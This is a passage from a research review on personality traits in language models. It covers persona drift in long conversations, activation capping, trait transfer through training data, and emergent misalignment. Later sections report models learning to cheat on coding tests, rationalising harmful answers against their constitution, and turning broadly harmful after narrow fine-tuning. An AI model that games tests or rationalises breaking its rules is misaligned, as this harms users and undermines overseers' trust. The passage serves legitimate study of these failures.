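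Common checks against human ratings may not detect when a high score reflects exaggeration. For *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can distinguish a strong trait from a weak one, but not whether a text that scores 95 expresses the trait more convincingly than one that scores 75 or only exaggerates it more.

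A judge with a simpler task has less room for this kind of error. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses the judge's score only to sort replies into three broad groups. Four people who saw neither the score nor the intended trait checked 100 of the replies and found a clear trait in 79% of them. Taubenfeld and colleagues had their judge decide only which of two actions a reply recommended, and it agreed with their own labels on all 100 replies they checked. When Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences, their judge only had to choose between two traits. However, with these methods a single reply gives little information about how strong the trait is.

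### Prompted traits and trained traits

The evidence for a gap between self-report and behaviour comes from prompted personas and unmodified models. Serapio-García et al., Han et al. and Kocielnik et al. induced traits with prompts, while Taubenfeld et al. and Contreras compared models as their developers had released them. None of the five studies tested a trait produced by neuron edits, steering vectors or fine-tuning for personality, so they can't settle whether such traits affect behaviour. Serapio-García et al.'s positive results may not apply to those traits.

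Some indirect evidence suggests that training alone doesn't close the gap between trait scores and behaviour. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less. But their self-reports still predicted their behaviour in the tasks poorly.

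Other evidence suggests that training a trait can change behaviour where a prompt doesn't. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. Dhoot and colleagues' models also remained cautious when making decisions in unfamiliar formats, although their training had already been about decisions. Neuron edits can ruin a model's arithmetic, so they clearly affect more than self-description, but arithmetic errors don't show that a model behaves neurotically.

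For now, a high trait score for an edited or fine-tuned model is evidence only of how it answers the kind of question it was tested on. To support a broader claim, researchers could give the same model a questionnaire and a behavioural task in separate conversations, without naming the trait in either prompt.

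## Whether traits last through long conversations and new contexts

A model can describe itself the same way throughout a conversation while its behaviour gradually changes. Researchers call a gradual departure from the assigned or default persona "persona drift". They use the term for traits set by a prompt, traits set by training or editing, and chatbots' default helpful-assistant manner. Results for one of these may not hold for the others, since a prompt can lose influence during a conversation while trained weights stay the same.

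### Traits set by a prompt

In an influential early study, Li et al. (2024), a different team from the one behind BIG5-CHAT, found that a model departed significantly from its system prompt within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the model was LLaMA-2-70B talking to a copy of itself.

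Li et al. suggested that the cause was attention decay. For each new token, the attention part of a layer divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in the context. If token $j$ has the score $s_j$, the share that goes to the prompt is

$$a_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}$$

The conversation adds only to the denominator of the prompt's share of attention. If every token had the same score, a 200-token persona prompt would get half the attention after 200 tokens of conversation and 5% after 3,800. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can keep attending to an important instruction, so the formula shows only how the prompt's share could shrink. Li et al. proposed a remedy that guarantees the prompt a minimum share of attention.

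Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tested seven newer models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their personas had high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms instead of Big Five traits. A clinical questionnaire for these symptoms comes in matching versions for the person and for an observer, so the researchers could compare the two. Each model talked about a typical workday for 18 turns with a neutral partner that only asked simple questions. At three points, the model filled in the questionnaire about itself, and three language models rated the conversation so far. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 36, were:

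| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None assigned | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but the observers' ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by a fifth. The models still had their persona descriptions in context when they answered the questionnaire, so their stable answers mostly show that they could still use them when asked directly. The observers' ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

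Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the symptom ratings may have fallen even if the models stayed equally faithful to the persona. The conversation may have moved to subjects that gave symptoms less chance to appear, the bland partner may have discouraged them, or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. The raters did agree less with one another as the conversations grew. But they read each conversation from the first turn, so strongly symptomatic early replies still counted at turn 18 and may have hidden part of the decline.

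Leins and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then had models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The conversations had 28 turns, half of them from the student. Without any intervention, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. The judges saw only the latest four turns each time, so a growing transcript can't explain this fall. Judging by the rate of decline that the researchers fitted to the later turns, about 8 of the 20 points were lost by turn 8. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

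### Reminding the model of its persona

Leins and colleagues mainly tested whether reminders could prevent this decline. They either repeated the whole persona prompt or inserted a two-sentence reminder to follow it. They did this at three fixed points, or whenever the symptom score moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent and earlier behaviour and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply.

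| Intervention | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Whole persona prompt | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona prompt | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

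The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when the interventions could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the loss was 7.7 points even with the specific instructions, compared with 19.9 without intervention.

Reminders had a brief effect. With the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed between two ratings when a reminder came between them, and fell by about 5 points when none did. Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of interventions because the score crossed the threshold so often.

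The figure of 87% probably overstates how well specific instructions preserve a persona, because the model that wrote them worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges then scored, and from the judges' own earlier ratings. A separate measure, such as whether people still recognised the persona, would be fairer. The result still weakens the case that a change of subject was the main cause of the decline, since a model in the same kind of conversation could show many more symptoms when another model told it which ones were missing.

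### A change of situation

A durable trait also has to persist in new situations. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, put models in 12 situations: six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or divorce. They stated the situation in the prompt, for example "You have recently experienced job loss", and gave the model a Big Five questionnaire that scored each trait out of 60 points.

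Some scores changed a lot. After a simulated divorce, GPT-4o-mini without an assigned personality scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. The software around the model also affected the size of the change. A change of place typically lowered GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score by about 2 points, but when the model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several places.

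Scores changed less when the prompt specified a personality. When the prompt set GPT-4o-mini's extraversion high, a divorce lowered it by only 3.3 points, and when the prompt set it low, it rose by 0.7. Yu and colleagues conclude that high settings restrain change and low settings amplify it. This may partly be because a score near the end of a scale has room to move in only one direction. The persona with low neuroticism started at 13.5, close to the bottom, and rose by 6.2 after a divorce, while the persona with high neuroticism started at 55.1 and fell by 2.7.

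These changes don't necessarily mean that the model failed to keep its personality. A person who has just divorced might well report more anxiety, and a model playing that person should too. Yu and colleagues measured the traits only by questionnaire, so the results don't show whether the traits would also change in the model's behaviour. They also tested GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning in some of the situations, but they contradict themselves about the result. In the detailed analysis they link divorce and job loss to lower accuracy, but in their summary of the finding they write that such situations tend to improve reasoning.

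They also write that models often react to life events ten times as strongly as people do, but their figures don't allow that comparison. For divorce, they give average coefficients of 0.05 for people, 6.27 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.07 for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet they report that Claude's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points after a divorce, which is hard to reconcile with 0.07 if all three coefficients use the same scale.

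### Trained and edited traits

The main evidence on whether traits stored in the weights last comes from simulated schoolchildren. In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,814 teacher-student exchanges from real lessons. They rewrote each student's answer in ten ways, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and fine-tuned three open models on each version with LoRA, producing 30 models with one personality each.

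They then ran a ten-turn English lesson in which the persona instruction disappeared partway through. Replies could score from 0 (no fit with the persona) to 1 (perfect fit). The fine-tuned Qwen3 averaged 0.92, and all three fine-tuned models stayed at 0.8 or above in turns 6 to 10. GPT-4o, which got its persona only from the instruction, averaged 0.48 and fell below 0.50 in the later turns.

This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models no longer needed the instruction. It doesn't show that training lasts longer than a prompt that stays in place, because GPT-4o no longer had its prompt. Testing GPT-4o with the instruction left in, and Qwen3 without fine-tuning, would have helped. The simulated teacher also followed patterns from the same collection of lessons that supplied the training data, so the test shows that the trait lasted for ten turns in a familiar setting but gives little evidence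 about new settings.

Some personalities were harder to maintain than others. On single replies, the fine-tuned models scored 0.90 for high neuroticism, but 0.78 for high openness and 0.73 for high conscientiousness. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hesitant or incomplete answers are easier to sustain than thorough, idealised ones. The lower score for conscientiousness is a little surprising, since a conscientious student should be closer to a model's usual manner. The judge may find it harder to recognise a conscientious student when the model is thorough anyway.

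This is weak evidence that trained traits last. Ten turns are few compared with real use, and Maiya and colleagues tested character training only as far as the second reply. The evidence on new contexts is less encouraging, since the personas from character training became much harder to recognise when the models wrote emails as part of a longer task.

Deng and colleagues tested neuron edits on single replies, so their results don't show whether the traits last through a long conversation. The edit itself doesn't fade, but each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. Anxious early replies could therefore make later ones more anxious, and any loss of fluency could build up in the same way. A user's calm manner could also counteract the edit.

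### Drift from the default assistant

Even without a persona prompt, a chatbot has the persona of the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They drew up a list of 275 roles, including lawyer, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per model. A language model judged whether each answer fully played the role, partly played it or ignored it. The researchers discarded the answers that ignored the role and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in the remaining answers. This gave one vector for each role, or two if the model played the role fully in some answers and partly in others. They also computed a vector for the ordinary assistant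 from its answers to the same questions.

Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the directions along which such vectors differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The ordinary assistant was 3% of the total range from the end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the other leading directions.

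The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction. At each layer, the researchers subtract the average for all fully played roles from the average for the ordinary assistant:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Other teams use the same kind of subtraction to find a trait direction. The position of a new reply along $v$ shows how closely its activations resemble those of the ordinary assistant.

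Steering along the axis confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it introduced itself as a language model called Qwen. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it talked about praying to the god of the code.

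To measure drift, the researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models, which received no system prompt, stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever language model played the user.

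The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Practical questions and requests to edit a text kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and pressure to reflect on its own nature moved it away from that end.

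A position far from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely, though it isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, asked it an innocent question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

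### Limiting drift by capping activations

Lu and colleagues also describe activation capping, which prevents a model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, it changes the activation $h$ to

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\left(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\right)$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position the edit allows. If $\tau$ is 4, an activation at 6 stays as it is because it is above the minimum. An activation at 1 is 3 below the minimum, so the edit adds $3v$ to move it to 4. A constant steering vector would shift both activations by the same amount.

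The researchers set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which is roughly the ordinary assistant's average. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The maths benchmark was GSM8K, on which some neuron-edited models did badly, so this is better evidence of preserved ability than an MMLU score alone.

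The 60% applies to prompts that assign a harmful role. The evidence on drift during ordinary conversations is limited to a few replayed cases. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, which Llama endorsed. With capping, Llama acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using results from the same harmful prompts and benchmarks, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

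Capping protects the default assistant persona, so it could weaken a character that a developer has chosen, especially a theatrical or irreverent one. It doesn't prevent all role-play, though. In one conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

### Long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real coding-agent sessions donated by programmers, which are very different from fifteen turns with a simulated user. Its main example is a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

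They copied the session's context at 12 points and asked each copy questions such as what its favourite programming language was. Afterwards they threw the copy away, so that the questions couldn't influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap is

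$$\Delta=\text{score after filler}-\text{score after the real session}$$

A model typically said it had no preferences after filler, but after the real session it might say it preferred Python. Drift in this study therefore means a change in manner, which many users wouldn't mind.

On five questions about coding, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the average ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap. The other models were reading a transcript that a Claude model had produced, so they may have copied Claude's manner instead of drifting as they would in their own sessions.

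Some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps, rather than steadily over the session. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reset the drift. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points.

In the same 57 sessions, the drift was much smaller than in the main example. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested, the average gap was 0.165 points according to the main judge and about 1% of the scale according to a panel of five judges. Some judges disagreed about the direction of the drift, but the judges agreed on which models drifted more. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none. Models therefore seem to differ in how much they drift, but the average size of the effect is uncertain.

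The changes sometimes had practical consequences. After the main session, the four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output one bash command and nothing else. Several other models kept to the format but wrote far longer answers. Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens that identified the model as an AI assistant and showed the desired format. On other formats, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona worked equally well, so the improvement in format doesn't depend on restating the model's identity.

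### When an agent loses its persona prompt

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, replied to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the failure to the software around the model, which put the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, even though the conversation history was still complete.

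Paul had been receiving "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check for new tasks. When Fraile Navarro kept the persona in the system prompt, none of 46 tests produced a failure, including an exact replay of the incident. This counted against his first suspicion, that repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away. In the main experiment, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions with the persona in every system prompt and in 37 of 40 without it. A single heartbeat caused a failure in all ten sessions that had only one.

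Losing the prompt didn't always have this effect. The agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions where, instead of a heartbeat, it had a conversation full of references to its persona. In 20 other sessions, Fraile Navarro put the persona back in the system prompt just before the test message, which prevented the failure every time. In five more, the agent had already treated Paul as someone else, and putting the persona back made it speak as Paul again.

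The loss was sometimes hard to notice. After the user contradicted the agent, it resumed normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. In a follow-up, he asked agents that had resumed normal conversation who the user was talking to. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that still had the persona in the system prompt. He chose this way of classifying the answers after the coders had disagreed, but the original classification gave almost the same result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

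The study covers one model in one kind of software. Even with the persona removed, the system prompt contained more than 27,000 characters of the software's instructions. If these introduced the agent as Claude, the agent may have been following them rather than returning to an identity from its training.

### Why personas drift

The reminder experiments are consistent with fading attention to the prompt. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it, as one would expect if the original text had lost influence. This support is indirect, because Leins and colleagues didn't measure attention. Fading attention to the prompt can't explain drift from the default assistant, because Lu and colleagues' models had no system prompt.

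The content of the conversation seems to be a separate cause. Ding and colleagues asked the same final question after the real session and after filler of the same length, so the difference between the answers must come from what the earlier text contained. Sessions with their content shuffled and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real one, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular history. In the therapy-like conversations, by contrast, much of the movement followed the user's latest message.

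A return to the trained default would explain why Paul became Claude. Lu and colleagues' work shows signs of the same tendency. In a run without capping, Qwen accepted the role of the information broker, but a series of practical questions then brought it back to the assistant's usual range. After that, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of its attempts. But emotional conversations moved the same models away from the default, so not every long conversation ends there.

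Ko and Geiping found that both a model's own tendencies and its partner's influence shape its replies in a long conversation. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and compared the replies using text embeddings, which represent each reply as a list of numbers. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies fell in a different region of the embedding space from other models' replies, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each tended to move toward the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku drew other models toward its own style, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. The embeddings capture wording and style as well as any persona, so different regions don't necessarily mean different personas.

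These explanations are partly compatible. Fading attention can weaken a prompted persona, and the model may then revert to its trained default. The ADHD experiments can't separate the explanations, because the ordinary assistant shows almost no symptoms and a neutral partner wouldn't elicit any. A partner with a strong conversational style would make the test more informative. The conversation would be the more likely cause if the model came to resemble that partner, and the trained default would be more likely if it came to resemble the ordinary assistant.

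Training may have changed a model's default personality, but the conversation can still influence the trait, as it did in Maiya and colleagues' models that had completed only the first stage of character training.

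## What further training does to a trait

Further training, unlike a conversation, changes a model's weights, and its effect on a trait depends on the training's purpose. A company might train a new model on text written by a model that has the trait, and the new model could pick it up. It might fine-tune the original model for another job, such as writing code, and unintentionally weaken the trait. Or it might train the model specifically to remove the trait. Researchers have studied copying and deliberate removal more thoroughly than accidental loss.

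### Training a successor on a model's outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when each model is trained on text from the previous one. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They used seven traits: a mystical, effusive manner ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. The lucky model's reply to a user who complains of having too little time includes "your golden thread will guide you through".

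They first fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples of the trait, which gave them a seed model. The seed model answered open-ended questions about everyday dilemmas, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. That copy then wrote the training data for the next one:

$$M_j=\mathrm{FT}(M_{\text{initial}},D_j),\qquad D_{j+1}\sim M_j(P)$$

Here FT is fine-tuning, $P$ is the set of questions and $D_j$ is the set of answers used in cycle $j$. Every cycle starts from the initial model, so a trait can reach the next model only through the text.

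GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. If $s$ is the average score, a trait counts as amplified when

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\left[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\right]\ge 15$$

Suppose the seed model scores 40 and the next six models score 45, 62, 50, 48, 56 and 30. The 62 comes too early to count, but the 56 in the fifth cycle is 16 points above the seed model's score. The rule is lenient here, because it counts this run as amplification even though the trait then fades. But a seed model that scores above 85 can never meet the rule, because the scale ends at 100.

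In most runs the trait stayed about the same or decayed. More data helped maintain it. When Qwen3-4B was trained on 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, its bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing stronger.

The trait was amplified in only a few cases, and these were very sensitive to small changes in the setup. With 24 seed examples of the lucky trait, and 30 or 40 answers per cycle after that, the trait grew until the model wrote little except rows of lucky emojis. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle, although two more examples should, if anything, have strengthened the trait. The growth with 24 examples may have been an accident, since the trait never grew when Roe and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times from the same seed model, changing only the random choices made afterwards.

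When they repeated amplified runs with the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repetitions, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model, it grew in 1 of 170. The tiny seed sets partly explain this difference. For hopelessness, 14 examples produced a trait level of 5%, 16 produced 40% and 18 produced 80%, so a slightly different training run could leave the seed model with almost no trait to pass on.

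The researchers also had models write free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale how future models would learn from web pages written by earlier ones. The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

By contrast, repeated DPO strengthened lucky and bliss a lot, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. In each cycle, the preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and training continued from the latest weights. The replies mostly remained coherent, though in the runs examined most closely their sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. When the researchers reset the weights before each cycle, the traits mostly stopped growing. They still grew with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but only until the second cycle.

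Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training, in which each model starts from the previous one's weights. That doesn't seem to be enough, because the trait didn't grow when they trained continually on documents. Strong growth probably also needs a reward for being less like the initial model, which DPO provides and plain imitation doesn't.

A company that keeps updating a chatbot on its users' preferences nearly meets both conditions. Sycophancy is an obvious example of a trait that could grow this way, because people may like being agreed with. In the experiment, however, the preferred reply always came from the newer model. Real users might stop preferring a chatbot once its flattery became absurd.

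### Traits in text that doesn't mention them

A model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait from it even when the text has no visible connection with that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to give a teacher model a preference for one animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any sample that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a student model on 7,500 of the rest. They measured how likely the student was to begin its reply with that animal when asked for its favourite animal.

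On average, the probability rose by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for students that learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The rise was 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but the smallest Qwen model showed none. The teacher and student in these experiments were copies of the same model, because earlier work had found reliable transfer only between models that share a starting point. A company that trains each version from the same base model meets this condition, and it can't remove the trait by deleting the sentences that express it.

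A penalty on early change reduced the transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities $p_\theta$ have moved from the original model's $p_0$. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. With number sequences, the average rise in the trait fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. When the students learned from worked maths solutions instead, it fell from 3.3 to 0.85, while their average gain on GSM8K hardly changed (23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it). Applying the penalty only in the last pass worked less well, presumably because the student had already picked up the trait.

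### Training on something else

None of these results shows whether a trait survives training on unrelated data. In Roe and colleagues' main experiment, each new model starts without the trait and learns it from text that expresses it, so the experiment tests whether the trait can be copied into a new model. In their repeated DPO, each cycle starts from the previous cycle's weights, but the data always expresses the trait and so reinforces it.

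None of the fine-tuning studies described earlier trained a Big Five trait into a model and then trained the same model on something else. *Personality Vector* came closest by merging personality changes with the changes from other training, but it also scaled the personality changes up and the others down. The available evidence comes from models trained to hold certain values or to follow a written character.

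*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested how further training affects concern for animals in a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers instilled this concern through midtraining, a stage between pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text) and fine-tuning. Further training on general helpfulness weakened the concern significantly, while training on code preserved it. The concern also weakened with a second helpfulness dataset and a different training method. The researchers suggest that helpfulness and compassion compete for the same internal representations. A simpler possibility is that helpfulness data teaches a model how to respond to requests for advice, where compassion would show, while code has little effect on those responses. The result covers one model and one midtraining dataset, but it suggests that the trait's survival depends on whether the new data teaches a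 competing way to answer.

How well a trait lasts probably also depends on when in training the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that extra fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining data included positive text about AI stayed better aligned than the comparison models after all of them went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that a persona direction found during pretraining can still steer the finished model. This shows that the model can still express the persona, but not that it does so without steering.

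Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late training more directly. They inserted short first-person reflections, written to fit a constitution, into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and others only at the end. All then had the same fine-tuning. The early group followed the constitution better and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas. Its advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one with 3 billion, which also had five times as much pretraining data. Late training was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

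Even models trained on the persona early needed suitable fine-tuning afterwards. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning answers didn't match the persona, so training a character early doesn't protect it from later training that teaches a different one.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on midtrained values as mixed. In one study it summarises, the values persisted through later reinforcement learning, which has a model write its own answers and strengthens whatever earns a high score. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also make a model less faithful to a character assigned in a prompt, such as a kindergartener doing maths, because the reward favours standard solutions.

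### Training that rewards breaking character

A harder test is to reward a model for doing what its character forbids. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so any sign of them must come from the training. After three stages of character training, the model nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

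The researchers then rewrote harmful requests as maths problems and used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering them. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps and had almost caught up with the original model by 120. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the figure at 120 steps was 65%.

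Character training therefore delayed the change but didn't prevent it. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay didn't depend on that rule. Character training still affected how the models reasoned about the rules they broke. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade is only a small weapon. After the same training, the original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

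In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where cheating could earn a reward. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Part of the character survived on written tasks unlike the coding ones, where the new training had less influence. On those tasks, the character-trained models cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

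The pro-American preference is the closest case to accidental loss. It often weakened, although neither kind of training was designed to change the models' view of America. In one of the three versions of the constitution, the other rules derive from the one about America, so rewarding a model for breaking those rules might also have weakened the preference. That can't explain any losses under the other two versions.

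A developer might limit such losses with a method from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which penalises the model during fine-tuning when its behaviour under a reference prompt moves away from its behaviour before fine-tuning. The researchers used this penalty to stop newly trained behaviour from spreading, and it worked even under prompts that the penalty hadn't covered. The same penalty should help to preserve a wanted trait if the model shows that trait under the reference prompt, but the researchers didn't test this on personality traits.

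### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Further training can also give a model a character that nobody intended. Maiya and colleagues trained their misaligned persona on purpose, but Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning on narrow data can cause broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) both describe the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

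Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that other kinds of bad training data can have the same effect as insecure code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones didn't. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

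Reinforcement learning also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, misaligned when the reward favoured wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier safety training gave partial protection, since a version without it became much more misaligned. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no real difference. A model's existing character may therefore resist some kinds of further training better than others.

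To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction in activation space. They compared the features before and after the harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they added each feature's direction to the model's activations, as with a steering vector, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

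The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had picked the feature partly for its increase in some of the same models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still passed the misalignment test, which is better evidence that the feature is useful. Clear misalignment appeared only at about 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

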